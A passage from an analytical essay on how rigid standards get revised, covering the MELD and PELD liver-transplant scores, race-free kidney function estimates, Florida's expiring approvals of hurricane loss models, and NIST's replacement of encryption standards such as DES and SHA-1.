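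*Improving Liver Allocation* (Cafarella, 2022) traces the authority to change MELD to the National Organ Transplant Act. The act requires the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), the national body that runs the waiting lists, to set medical criteria for allocating organs and to let the public comment on them. Federal regulations make OPTN's board responsible for the policies. In practice, a specialist committee drafts a change, the public comments on it and the board votes. Hospitals can decline an organ but cannot use their own ranking formula.

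### Two patients under three formulas

The original score uses three tests. Bilirubin is a waste product that a failing liver leaves in the blood, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine is a waste product from muscle that the kidneys remove. The 2016 version, MELD-Na, adds sodium, which often falls in advanced liver disease. MELD 3.0, in force since 2023, adds sex and albumin, a protein that the liver makes. OPTN's *Improving Liver Allocation* (2022), the notice of the latest change, contains all three formulas (ln is the natural logarithm):

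- **MELD** = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.20 × ln(INR) + 6.43
- **MELD-Na** = MELD + 1.32 × (137 − sodium) − 0.033 × MELD × (137 − sodium)
- **MELD 3.0** = 1.33 if female + 4.56 × ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 × (137 − sodium) − 0.24 × (137 − sodium) × ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 × ln(INR) + 11.14 × ln(creatinine) + 1.85 × (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 × (3.5 − albumin) × ln(creatinine) + 6

The rules limit the effect of extreme lab values. They count sodium below 125 as 125 and sodium above 137 as 137, and MELD-Na applied the sodium adjustment only to patients who scored above 11. The ceiling on creatinine was 4.0 in the first two versions and is 3.0 in MELD 3.0. Patients on regular dialysis get the ceiling value regardless of their measured creatinine.

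Suppose a woman with failing liver function and a man on dialysis are waiting for the same liver.

| | Woman | Man on dialysis |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 1.2 | 4.0, or 3.0 in MELD 3.0 |
| Bilirubin | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| INR | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Sodium | 130 | 137 |
| Albumin | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| **Original MELD** | 19 | 25 |
| **MELD-Na** | 24 | 25 |
| **MELD 3.0** | 25 | 24 |

In the original formula, the woman gets 1.7 points for creatinine, 5.2 for bilirubin and 5.3 for INR. With the constant of 6.4, her score is 18.7, rounded to 19. Her sodium is 7 units below 137, so MELD-Na adds 9.2 points and subtracts 4.4, for a total of 24. In MELD 3.0, she gets 6.3 points for bilirubin, 3.4 for sodium, 4.3 for INR, 2.0 for creatinine, 1.5 for albumin and 1.3 for being female. With the constant of 6, her score is 24.9, rounded to 25. The man's score drops from 25 to 24 because MELD 3.0 caps creatinine at a lower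 level, so the woman now gets the liver offer first, although neither patient's health has changed.

Women get the extra points because creatinine comes from muscle, and women tend to have less muscle than men. A woman with the same creatinine as a man therefore usually has worse kidney function. Earlier research cited by Cafarella found that this lowered women's scores by 1 to 2.4 points compared with those of men whose kidneys worked equally well.

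### Sodium and the seven-year delay

The case for adding sodium to the score rests on *Hyponatremia and mortality among patients on the liver-transplant waiting list* (2008). The researchers built a model using data on everyone who joined the adult list for a first liver transplant in 2005 and tested it on those who joined in 2006. At a given MELD score, each one-unit fall in sodium raised the risk of death by about 5 percent. Of the 477 patients in the 2006 group who died within 90 days, 32, or 7 percent, would have had a considerably higher score if sodium had counted. That is an upper limit on the lives saved, since giving one of them a liver would have meant that someone else did not get it.

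The study appeared in September 2008. The liver committee reported to the board on the change in June 2014, and the change took effect in 2016, more than seven years after publication. MELD probably meets the test for lock-in during much of that period, because the better formula was available, hospitals could measure sodium cheaply, and OPTN had the authority to act.

Brazil took even longer to add sodium to its liver waiting-list score. It had not yet done so when Freitas, Rampim and colleagues re-ranked 122 patients in the state of Paraná for *Impact of MELD Sodium on Liver Transplantation Waiting List* (2019). With sodium included, 30.3 percent of the patients moved up and 64.8 percent moved down. More moved down than up because one patient who jumps ahead can push many others down a place.

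### The evidence for MELD 3.0

*MELD 3.0* (Kim, Mannalithara and colleagues, 2021) re-estimated the formula using patients who joined the list from 2016 to 2018. It measured accuracy with the concordance statistic, roughly the chance that the patient who dies sooner in a pair has the higher score, which would be 0.5 if scores were random. The statistic was 0.862 for MELD-Na and 0.869 for MELD 3.0, so the new formula orders about seven more pairs in every thousand correctly. Adding sodium had brought a similar gain, from 0.868 to 0.877 in the data of the time.

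Of 514 patients who had died, 62 moved to a higher score tier under MELD 3.0 and 17 moved to a lower one, a net gain of 45, or 8.8 percent. The net gain was 14.9 percent for women and 4.1 percent for men.

Many survivors moved up too, so these percentages overstate the improvement. Based on the counts in Cafarella's briefing, a net of about 16 percent of all women on the list moved up a tier, slightly more than among the women who died. By this measure, MELD 3.0 corrects women's position relative to men but does not rank women better among themselves. It does rank men better among themselves, since a net of only about 1 percent of all male candidates moved up.

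OPTN also wanted to know how the new formula would affect the whole list. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which analyses the network's data, maintains a simulator for this purpose. It takes records of real patients and donated livers from past years, shuffles their arrival times, ranks the patients for each liver under the formula being tested, and estimates who would get a transplant and who would die waiting. Analysts run it ten times for each formula and average the results.

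Kim and colleagues simulated three years and counted 7,788 deaths on the list under MELD 3.0, compared with 7,850 under MELD-Na. Stanford Medicine (2022) put the difference at about 20 deaths a year. *Meld 3.0 for Liver Allocation* (Kwong, Weaver and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate one-year simulation, which found no substantial change in deaths but almost equal transplant rates for women and men. For every 100 patient-years of waiting, women received 38.8 transplants and men 42.3 under MELD-Na, compared with 41.2 and 40.8 under MELD 3.0. The case for the change was therefore mostly about fairness, since any reduction in deaths was small and uncertain.

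The committee had a draft of the paper before it was published, and SRTR built six other models for comparison. Those that included sex predicted about as well as MELD 3.0. The committee chose MELD 3.0 because it had been rescaled to keep the familiar range, so a score of 28 would still mean roughly what doctors expected. The board approved it in June 2022, and it took effect on July 13, 2023, nineteen months after the journal issue that carried the paper. Researchers had been reporting since 2007 that creatinine put women at a disadvantage, so women waited about sixteen years for the correction.

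### Results since July 2023

Allison Kwong, one of MELD 3.0's developers, compared the year before the change with the year after. According to the magazine Hep, women's share of transplants rose from 37.0 to 41.7 percent. The share of women who died or became too sick for a transplant within 90 days fell from 14.4 to 9.1 percent. For men it fell from 9.9 to 7.7 percent, partly because new technology had made more donor livers usable. The gap between the sexes shrank from 4.5 percentage points to 1.4. UPMC, a hospital group in Pittsburgh, made a similar comparison and also found that the gap narrowed but did not close.

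Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues (2026) say in *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* that MELD 3.0 failed to close the gap between women and men. But in their own figures, the gap in 180-day survival on the waiting list narrowed after the change, from about 0.95 percentage points to 0.5. Survival declined for both sexes, from 92.9 to 92.3 percent for women and from 93.9 to 92.8 percent for men. Their headline result, a 16 percent higher risk of death for women, combines both periods, so it cannot show whether the change helped.

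The study has other problems. It describes two groups that each joined the list over 443 days, but the dates it gives span 324 and 417 days. It also stops following patients once they leave the list, so it misses the deaths of people whom hospitals removed as too sick. Kwong's measure is better here because it includes those removals. However, she helped develop the score, and her comparison cannot separate the effect of the formula from the effect of the larger supply of livers.

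That uncertainty comes from changing the formula for everyone on the same day, which leaves no patients on the old score for comparison. Men are an imperfect control group because the change affected them too.

### Objections to the revised score

The American Society of Transplantation's main concern was that doctors might withhold albumin to protect a patient's place on the list. Hospitals often give albumin to very sick patients by infusion, which raises its level in the blood and lowers the MELD 3.0 score. The committee replied that albumin affects the score least in the patients who most often get infusions. Low albumin can add up to four points for a patient with normal creatinine, but none for one with a creatinine of 2.5. The committee added that doctors can also influence INR and still correct it when a patient needs them to. The reply is reasonable, but only observing doctors can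 show whether they withhold albumin, because the simulator uses records of past patients, whose doctors had no reason to withhold it.

Other critics wanted points for height instead of sex. A short patient of either sex has trouble finding a liver that fits, while a tall, muscular woman gets 1.33 points she may not need. The committee's data linked sex more closely to the risk of death and height more closely to the chance of getting a transplant. Since MELD is supposed to predict death, the committee chose sex and left the problem of size for a later reform. Di Napoli and colleagues suspect that this is one reason a gap remains.

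The revised score moved about 3.5 percent of candidates in Kim and colleagues' test data to a lower tier. Federal regulations required OPTN to consider protecting people already on the list from being treated less favourably than before. The committee considered this and declined, arguing that a lower score was probably more accurate and that protecting men's old positions would preserve an advantage they should not have had. The argument is sound for the group, but a patient who had planned around a score of 25 was still worse off when it fell.

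### The children's score

Children under 12 have a separate score, PELD, which OPTN did not revise between 2002 and 2023. By then researchers had found that it understated the risk of death by as much as 17 percent, and hospitals had obtained exceptions for almost two-thirds of the children on the list. The exceptions probably kept PELD in place longer, because a hospital that can get around an inaccurate score for its own patient has less reason to push for a better formula.

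The same body set the rules for MELD and for PELD, the children's score, and both used routine tests, but there were too few children for a reliable simulation. In the public comments in OPTN's *Improving Liver Allocation*, a society of paediatric liver specialists said that SRTR had not run a simulation for this reason, and asked for close monitoring after the change. OPTN approved the new score anyway. A model can therefore be replaced without simulation, but the board had to accept more uncertainty to do so.

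### Kidney estimates and the race term

Waiting time counts heavily in the ranking for kidneys. A patient who is not yet on dialysis starts to accumulate it when the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, falls to 20. Laboratories calculate eGFR from creatinine, age and sex, and for years they also used race. For a man with raised creatinine, a widely used equation from 2009 and its 2021 replacement are:

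- **2009:** 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age, × 1.159 if Black
- **2021:** 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6, the 2009 equation gives an eGFR of 18.6 if he is not Black and 21.5 if he is, so he starts to accumulate waiting time only if he is not Black. The 2021 equation gives 19.7 regardless of race, so he qualifies either way. Patients who are not Black now get a slightly higher estimate than before, so some of them will qualify a little later.

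The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force in 2020, which recommended an equation without race. OPTN's board banned race-based estimates in June 2022, and the ban took effect on July 27, less than a year after the new equation appeared. According to SRTR's *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (2024), hospitals may use any formula that has no race variable, so OPTN's rule does not tie them to one equation.

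The ban did not help Black patients who had already joined the list late. In December 2022 the board unanimously approved a remedy, described in OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*. Every kidney programme had a year from January 5, 2023 to find the affected patients, notify them and apply to have their waiting time backdated.

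By June 2025, 21,119 patients had received a total of 51,061 years of additional waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years per patient, according to HealthDay's (2026) report on a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues. The average wait for a kidney is three to five years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Khazanchi's team found that the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and no significant change among everyone else. If the number of kidneys had been fixed, other candidates would have received about 2.4 fewer transplants per 1,000 listings, so a growing supply may have hidden their loss.

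The remedy missed many people because it depended on old laboratory results. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital. Only 109 got waiting time back. Another 104 lacked the necessary records, and nine had died. Liver patients had no comparable remedy because a liver score reflects how sick a patient is now, so there was no lost waiting time to restore.

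### Why replacement was possible

| Change | New formula published | In force | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium in MELD | September 2008 | 2016 | More than 7 years |
| MELD 3.0 | December 2021 | July 2023 | 19 months |
| Race-free kidney estimates | 2021 | July 2022 | Less than a year |

OPTN made all three changes and could apply each one to every hospital at once. No hospital could choose whichever score favoured its own patient, as mortgage lenders can now do with credit scores. But OPTN had the same power between 2008 and 2016, so that alone does not explain why the later changes were faster. Public pressure over unequal treatment probably helped.

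MELD also cost little to replace. Nobody collects a royalty on it, so no supplier had revenue to defend, and its inputs are tests that hospitals already run. But requiring routine inputs can keep out a better test indefinitely, because hospitals have little reason to run a test that the score doesn't use. The committee rejected cystatin C, a measure of kidney function that does not depend on race, because too few liver patients had results for it.

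The national records made it possible to test a new formula before anyone depended on it. Published historical credit scores allowed similar tests for mortgages, but covered only people who got a loan. OPTN's records cover everyone on the waiting list, including those who died without an offer. But they omit people whom no hospital listed, and nobody can observe how long a transplanted patient would have lived without the transplant.

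The changeover took four weeks. According to a guide for hospitals, also part of OPTN's *Improving Liver Allocation*, hospitals could enter the new data from June 15, 2023, and received weekly reports showing each patient's old and new scores. The network's computers switched to MELD 3.0 on July 13. Any patient with a missing test result dropped to a score of 6, which gave hospitals a strong reason to finish entering the data on time.

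OPTN planned to monitor the results, and Schnellinger (2024) published an early check the following May, *MELD 3.0 and PELD-CR Six Month Monitoring Report*. But monitoring is weaker than built-in revision because it does not require anyone to re-estimate the formula. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a review of US organ allocation, notes that earlier versions of MELD lost accuracy as the causes of liver disease changed, and suggests a model that adjusts over time. MELD 3.0 still uses weights estimated from patients who joined the list between 2016 and 2018.

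## Florida's recurring approval of hurricane loss models

Florida law sets dates for reviewing the computer models that home insurers use to predict hurricane losses, whereas no rule sets a deadline for re-estimating the liver score. A state commission must revise its standards for the hurricane models every odd-numbered year, and each approval expires unless the model passes again under newer standards. Florida accepts any model that meets the standards, and insurers choose among the six that currently qualify.

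### From simulated storms to an insurance rate

An insurer can price car insurance from its own claims because accidents happen every day. A town may go fifty years without a major hurricane, so its past claims are a poor guide to its risk. A catastrophe model makes up for the missing claims data by simulating thousands of possible storms.

*Model Uncertainty and the Pricing of Hurricane Risk in Florida* (Heitfield, 2026) describes the three modules that most of these models share. The hazard module uses the federal record of Atlantic storm tracks, which goes back to the 1850s, to build a catalogue of possible storms, each with a path, strength and probability. It then estimates the wind at each property. The vulnerability module estimates damage from the wind speed and features such as construction type and storm shutters. The financial module applies the deductible and other policy terms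 to calculate what the insurer would pay.

Suppose only two kinds of storm can hit a house. A moderate one comes once in 20 years on average and does $12,000 of damage, and a severe one comes once in 100 years and does $90,000. With a $6,000 deductible, the insurer pays $6,000 after a moderate storm and $84,000 after a severe one. Its expected loss is $300 a year from moderate storms plus $840 from severe ones, or $1,140. The insurer adds its expenses, reinsurance and profit to get the hurricane part of the premium.

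If a second model estimates that the severe storm occurs once in 70 years, the expected loss rises to $1,500. The historical record is too short to show which frequency is right.

Florida began to regulate hurricane loss models after Hurricane Andrew caused heavy losses in 1992 and several insurers failed. In 1995 the legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, a panel of experts, to judge the new models. Under the law that created the commission, *Fla. Stat. 627.0628*, expert review is meant to settle disputes among actuaries and to provide "both immediate and continuing improvement" in the methods used to set rates.

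### What approval permits

An insurer that wants to change its rates files the new rates with the state's Office of Insurance Regulation, which checks that they are neither excessive nor inadequate. The hurricane portion of the rates must come from a model the commission has accepted, and the insurer may not adjust that model. According to Insurance Journal, a 2023 law also lets insurers use an average of two or more models.

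The regulator can reject a rate even if the insurer calculated it with an accepted model. It can compare the insurer's filing with the results of a public model, built by researchers at Florida International University, that has passed the same review as the commercial models.

Each acceptance covers one version of a model with specified settings. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2023) confirmed in a letter to the modelling firm Impact Forecasting that it had accepted Version 1.0 of the firm's model on June 10, 2021, and that the acceptance would expire on November 1, 2023. The firm therefore needed a new acceptance within two and a half years. Insurers may use a model in filings for 120 days after its acceptance expires.

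### One cycle, from 2025 to 2029

The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) contains the rules and timetable for the current cycle:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 28, 2025 | Commission adopts the revised standards |
| November 1, 2026 | Deadline for vendors to submit models |
| January 2027 | Commission reviews the submissions and lists deficiencies |
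| January to April 2027 | Inspectors visit the vendors |
| April to May 2027 | Repeat visits, if necessary |
| May to July 2027 | Commission votes on each model |
| November 1, 2029 | Acceptances expire |

The commission's 38 standards fall into six groups: general, meteorological, statistical, vulnerability, actuarial and computing. The commission adopted the first set in June 1996 and has revised it 21 times since, every year until 2009 and then every two years after the legislature changed the schedule. The 2025 edition includes one standard on the use of artificial intelligence in models and another on its use in writing their software. It also requires vendors to use land-cover data from 2021 or later and the engineer who certifies a model to hold a Florida licence.

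A vendor must explain, with evidence, how its model meets every part of every standard. It must also submit expected losses for each ZIP code and certifications from experts in each field. If the vendor doesn't correct deficiencies on time, the review ends and it must wait for the next edition of the standards.

The vendors refused to reveal their formulas, which are trade secrets, in public meetings that their competitors could attend. The commission therefore sends a group of outside specialists, the Professional Team, to each vendor's office. In 2005 the legislature exempted these secrets from the state's public records and open meetings laws.

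Before the visit, the team sends a letter listing the issues it wants to discuss. On site, it examines the code and data, including any insurance claims data the vendor has received since its last submission. The vendor must also run the model while the team watches, so that the vendor cannot tune it just to produce the desired results. The team may react to a proposed correction but must not tell the vendor how to fix a problem. It deletes its digital notes on trade secrets before leaving.

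These visits are short. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Moody’s Professional Team Report* (2025) covers four days in March 2025. The Commission's *Verisk Professional Team Report* (2025) covers four days that month and a further session on April 3. Four days would be too few to check a large model from scratch, but for returning vendors the professional team concentrates on what has changed and samples the rest.

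The commission then discusses the trade secrets in a closed session and votes in public. A model fails if a majority rejects it on even one standard. The vendor has 30 days to appeal and must wait for the next edition if the appeal fails.

The process depends on having qualified people to vote. In November 2025, five of the commission's twelve seats were vacant, including those for experts in meteorology, statistics and computer systems. The state's chief financial officer appoints all five members, and their terms end when the officer's does, so all five seats can become vacant at once. The Professional Team, which advises the commission but does not vote, still had specialists in all three fields.

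### Changes between reviews

If a vendor discovers that the model its clients use differs from the accepted one, it has 14 days to correct the model, provided expected losses differ by no more than 1 percent in every ZIP code. A larger difference in any ZIP code suspends the acceptance immediately, and the vendor loses the acceptance if it has not fixed the problem within 60 days.

Updates that leave Florida's results unchanged go through quickly. On June 20, 2025, Moody's requested one for the software platform that runs its model, and the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2025) replied six days later.

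An improvement that changes expected losses normally has to wait for the next full review. If a vendor finished a better model in December 2026, a month after the deadline, it would have to submit the model under the 2027 standards. If the timetable stays the same, the vote would come in mid-2029, about two and a half years after the model was finished. By comparison, VantageScore 4.0 took more than six years from the start of its review to its first use by mortgage lenders.

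### Standards for many models

Florida mandates standards, not a particular model, so an insurer can adopt a better model once it passes while its competitors can keep using the old one. Insurers also have little need to coordinate on a model, because they sell policies, not securities that investors must compare by a common score.

Expiry also puts the burden of proof on the vendor, which has to show that its model still deserves acceptance. The commission has no old model to defend, and if the vendor does nothing, its model can no longer be used in Florida rate filings. Certificates for encryption products expire for a similar reason. OSHA, by contrast, has to prove that an old exposure limit is inadequate before it can replace it.

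Repeated review is expensive for vendors, and a small company has fewer sales over which to spread the cost. Newcomers must also submit an analysis of how sensitive their results are to each input, which established vendors can often skip. Nine organisations have had a hurricane model accepted since 1996, but no newcomer was accepted between the public model, under the 2006 standards, and Karen Clark & Company, under the 2017 standards. The company's founder was an industry veteran who had created the first catastrophe modelling firm. Impact Forecasting followed under the 2019 standards.

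Three organisations no longer take part in Florida's reviews. The latest to leave, Applied Research Associates, passed under every edition of the standards from 1999 to 2021 but has no acceptance under the 2023 edition. It may have left because the reviews cost too much or for other business reasons.

The commission's principles require it to weigh the costs of review and not to restrict competition. It also publishes the final submissions of accepted models, which is more useful to new vendors because they can see how rivals met each standard. The market is small, with six models in use, but more open than the market for mortgage scores.

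### How far accepted models differ

Heitfield, an economist at the Federal Reserve, compared the expected losses from seven accepted models in each ZIP code. He divided the standard deviation of the seven estimates by their average, which gives 0 when the models agree. In 2021 this measure averaged 0.31 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. The average expected loss was about $4.25 a year per $1,000 of insured value, before any deductible. For a house insured for $300,000, that is $1,275 a year, and a typical model's estimate would be about $400 higher or lower.

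All seven vendors had much the same data, so Heitfield attributes the differences between their estimates mainly to their assumptions and judgments. For example, some give less weight to old storms, and they estimate damage from different mixtures of claims data, engineering studies and expert opinion. The commission calls all these models accurate, meaning that they meet its standards. Their estimates contradict each other, so they cannot all be correct.

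The spread between the models is good evidence that common standards do not make all models alike. But the models could still share an error, because they all start from the same storm record and the commission has reviewed only computer simulations, which it considers the only widely accepted method. If the record is misleading, every model could be wrong in the same direction, and the spread would not reveal it.

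The spread also lets insurers raise their premium limit by choosing a model with a higher estimate. Suppose the regulator lets an insurer charge up to 25 percent more than its expected loss. For the house in the earlier example, the model that predicts $1,140 would allow a premium of $1,425, and the one that predicts $1,500 would allow $1,875. An insurer that wants to charge more than $1,425 will file the higher estimate even if it believes the lower one. Mortgage lenders choosing between credit scores have the opposite incentive. If the regulator calculated the limit from its own model, the insurer's choice of model would not affect it. Heitfield thinks Florida's regulator probably relies partly on the insurer's model and partly on its own.

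He tested the effect on premiums in 560 ZIP codes, where about three-quarters of Floridians live. A 10 percent reduction in the spread would have saved a typical homeowner between $50 and $90 in 2021. The lower figure is more convincing because it comes from changes within the same ZIP codes after vendors updated their models, so permanent differences between places can't explain it. But it rests on only two years of data, and it can't show that insurers pick the highest estimate, because they may instead charge more when experts disagree about a risk.

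Heitfield suggests that regulators could require insurers to use a blend of models. The 2023 law permits a blend but doesn't require it, so an insurer can still file the single model that suits it best. If the regulator endorsed only one model, insurers could no longer choose among them, but it would also be harder to see how much the premium depends on the modeller's judgment.

### The short-term forecasts of 2006

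After the severe hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005, the three main vendors, AIR, EQECAT and RMS, doubted that the long-term average was still a good guide. In 2006 each introduced a version of its model that estimated average losses for the next five years. (The three companies now belong to Verisk, Cotality and Moody's.)

The scientific argument was that hurricanes become more frequent when the Atlantic is warm. RMS (2011) argued that a long-term average is therefore too low in active periods and too high in quiet ones. *A Review of the Performance of Near Term Hurricane Models* (Clark, 2009) recounts that AIR based its version on a five-year forecast of sea temperatures and that two academic hurricane experts reviewed the work. RMS asked climate scientists to agree on an estimate. *Evaluation of RMS Hurricane Damage Forecast 2006-2010* (Pielke, 2009) reports that RMS predicted insured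 losses from 2006 to 2010 would be 40 percent above the historical average.

A 40 percent increase would have added $456 to the $1,140 expected loss in the earlier example. Florida's regulators refused to let insurers base rates on the new forecasts. The commission's standards tie a model's storm frequencies to a common set of past hurricanes, and a five-year forecast is designed to depart from that record. Because the commission accepts a model only with specified settings, vendors could keep a long-term version for Florida filings and sell the short-term one for other uses. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2011), AIR offered clients both versions.

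The five years turned out to be quiet. The forecasts below come from a report by Karen Clark & Company, which Artemis summarised. The report assumed a long-term average of $10 billion a year.

| | Insured US hurricane losses, 2006–2010 | Excess over actual losses |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term average | $50.0 billion | $34.8 billion |
| AIR | $60.4 billion | $45.2 billion |
| RMS | $67.2 billion | $52.0 billion |
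| EQECAT | $68.2 billion | $53.0 billion |
| Actual losses | $15.2 billion | |

Pielke (2010) quotes Clark's firm as concluding that such forecasts were not credible enough for pricing insurance or setting solvency standards. Clark had founded AIR in 1987, and her new firm later competed with all three vendors. RMS replied that its model estimated an annual average and did not predict how many hurricanes would strike in a particular five-year period.

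RMS had a point, because the long-term average was also far too high for those years. Five years without a disaster are only slight evidence against the higher forecast. Suppose hurricanes cost $5 billion in an ordinary year and $105 billion in a disastrous one. If disasters come in 5 percent of years, losses average $10 billion. If they come in 9 percent, the average is $14 billion, which is 40 percent higher, as in RMS's forecast. The chance of five years without a disaster is 77 percent in the first case and 62 percent in the second.

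But the same calculation supports Florida's decision. If five years of losses can hardly test a five-year forecast, regulators had no way to confirm it before homeowners paid premiums based on it. The forecasts also came from vendors whose clients included insurers seeking higher rates. Excluding the forecasts was reasonable given what anyone knew in 2006, and would have been even if the next five years had been stormy.

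The commission still revised its standards every year at the time, so the timetable did not keep them out. Delay was useful because the claim was hard to test and acting on it would have been costly. Neither reason applied to sodium in the liver score, so most of that seven-year delay brought no comparable benefit.

Caution has its own risk if hurricanes are becoming more destructive, because rates based on the past would be too low, and nobody might notice until a major storm bankrupted insurers, as Andrew did. The standards let vendors respond in part by adjusting the historical record, and some already give older storms less weight because they consider them less representative of today's climate. Short-term forecasts can also affect Florida premiums indirectly. Reinsurers, which cover part of an insurer's losses, may use models that Florida does not accept, and insurers can pass on some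 of what reinsurers charge them. If evidence of a lasting change becomes strong enough to justify different storm frequencies, the commission's next scheduled chance to write them into its standards is in 2027.

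## Federal encryption standards and the validation of products that use them

The US government puts expiry dates on its approvals of encryption products, as Florida does for hurricane models. But it endorses encryption methods separately from each product that uses them. It has replaced several outdated methods, though slowly. Product approvals can also discourage a company from fixing a security flaw.

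An encryption algorithm is a recipe for scrambling data with a secret number called a key. A toy version moves each letter forward in the alphabet by a number from 1 to 25, so with the key 3, CAB becomes FDE. The recipient moves the letters back by the same number. The recipe can be public as long as the key stays secret. A thief could break the toy version by trying all 25 keys, so real algorithms use keys long enough that nobody can try every possibility.

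The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, endorses algorithms by publishing them as Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS). Federal agencies must use these standards to protect sensitive unclassified data. Banks and technology companies usually adopt them too, partly to sell to the government and partly because both ends of a connection need the same algorithm.

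Programmers can implement a sound algorithm badly, for example by generating keys that a thief could guess. NIST therefore also runs the Cryptographic Module Validation Program with Canada's cybersecurity agency. A cryptographic module is the part of a product that does the encryption. NIST requires the module to pass even if its algorithms already have, and it treats data that an agency encrypts with an unvalidated module as unencrypted.

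### The replacement of DES

NIST's predecessor adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. IBM had designed it with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. DES has a 56-bit key, so there are about 72 quadrillion possible keys. The same year, the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman objected that a $20 million machine could find a key in a day.

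The government reviewed DES every five years and renewed it in 1983, 1988 and 1993. Before the 1988 renewal, the NSA wanted to replace it with secret algorithms of its own, but banks that had invested in DES equipment protested. In 1993 the engineer Michael Wiener published a design for a $1 million machine that would find a key in three and a half hours on average. NIST renewed DES anyway, but said it would consider alternatives at the 1998 review. These reviews were regular, but they were weaker than Florida's because officials could simply renew the old standard.

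In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, showed that it had built such a machine for less than $250,000. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second and found the right one in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of all possible keys.

NIST had already started looking for a successor to DES in January 1997, although people often credit this machine with ending DES. It asked the public what the new algorithm should do, then invited cryptographers from any country to submit designs, provided they would charge no royalties if they won. Fifteen designs qualified. The designers and other experts then spent two years attacking them in papers and at public conferences. They found an attack on Deutsche Telekom's entry at the conference where the company presented it.

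NIST chose five finalists in 1999 and selected a design by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen in October 2000. It published the design as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001, less than five years after the search began. The shortest AES key has 128 bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. The machine that cracked the older Data Encryption Standard in 1998 would need more than 100 billion billion years to try every 128-bit key.

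The competition worked well because rival teams were the people best able to find flaws in a design and had a reason to look for them. Under the royalty rule, no supplier would profit from keeping AES in place, the way FICO profited from the required mortgage score. Because a foreign team had publicly beaten IBM, users abroad had less reason to suspect that the NSA had planted a weakness.

NIST has also endorsed methods without a competition. In 2006 it approved a random number generator called Dual EC, which the NSA had promoted. A year later, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen its constants might be able to predict its output. NIST withdrew it only in 2014, after leaked NSA documents revived suspicions about it.

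AES has had no comparable trouble. It was still on the NSA's approved list for national security systems when Stern (2026) presented the list in March.

### Withdrawal dates and old uses

NIST withdrew DES in 2005, but its variant Triple DES lasted much longer. Triple DES runs DES three times with different keys, so banks could strengthen their encryption without replacing all their equipment. It is slower than AES and becomes unsafe when one key encrypts a lot of data. In 2019 NIST set a deadline of the end of 2023 to stop encrypting with it.

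NIST publishes a schedule with up to two dates for each old method. After the first date, vendors can no longer submit new modules that use it. On the second date, NIST moves existing certificates to a historical list. For some older methods of agreeing on keys, the two dates were 18 months apart, at the end of 2020 and in July 2022. Agencies may still use Triple DES to decrypt old data, because they need it to read their archives and decryption puts no new data at risk.

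The hash function SHA-1 has lasted even longer. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and a digital signature usually covers only the fingerprint. If a fraudster can create two contracts with the same fingerprint, a customer who signs the harmless one has also signed the other. In 2005 a team led by the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang showed that finding two different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint would take about 2,000 times less work than it should. In 2017 researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch institute, produced two such files, both PDFs.

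| Old method | Standard for its replacement | Last date for new use | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES | AES, 2001 | 2005 | 4 |
| Triple DES | AES, 2001 | End of 2023 | 22 |
| SHA-1 in most digital signatures | SHA-2, 2002 | End of 2013 | 11 |
| SHA-1 in other uses | SHA-2, 2002 | End of 2030 | 28 |

NIST's deadline for ending the use of SHA-1 in signatures came three years before anyone broke SHA-1 in practice, so the slow withdrawal was narrowly in time. The later deadline of 2030 for the remaining uses is easier to defend because many of them do not depend on whether someone can create two files with the same hash. But 2030 is still a long wait, since every product that keeps SHA-1 for these safe uses also leaves it available for unsafe ones.

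A published date gives equipment makers time to plan, and it spares NIST from having to win the same argument again at every review.

### How a patch can leave a product without a certificate

Suppose a company sells a firewall containing version 5.1 of a cryptographic module. It pays an accredited laboratory to test the module, and the laboratory sends its report to NIST. After the laboratory and the company answer NIST reviewers' questions, NIST issues a certificate that lasts five years and covers only version 5.1. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*, a guide from a security software vendor, tells buyers to match the certificate to the exact version they run, not just the product family.

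A year later, someone discovers a flaw in the module, and the company fixes it in version 5.2. An agency can then either install the patch and run an unvalidated module, or comply with the rule by keeping 5.1, which has a flaw that attackers know about. Installing the patch takes little money or effort, so the endorsement accounts for nearly all the difficulty of switching.

Vendors limit the problem by making the module as small as possible. The Heartbleed bug of 2014 was in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but outside its validated module, so the developers could fix it without affecting the certificate. NIST also has a shorter procedure for patches that correct publicly listed vulnerabilities, although the vendor still has to go through a laboratory and the review process.

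Flaws inside the module are harder to fix. In 2013 the OpenSSL project disclosed that the Dual EC generator in its validated module did not work at all. The module had passed its tests with the bug. The project decided not to repair the generator, in part because changing a validated module was expensive. Leaving it broken did no harm, since Dual EC was already discredited and nobody seems to have been using it, but fixing a serious bug would involve the same costs.

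### How long validation takes

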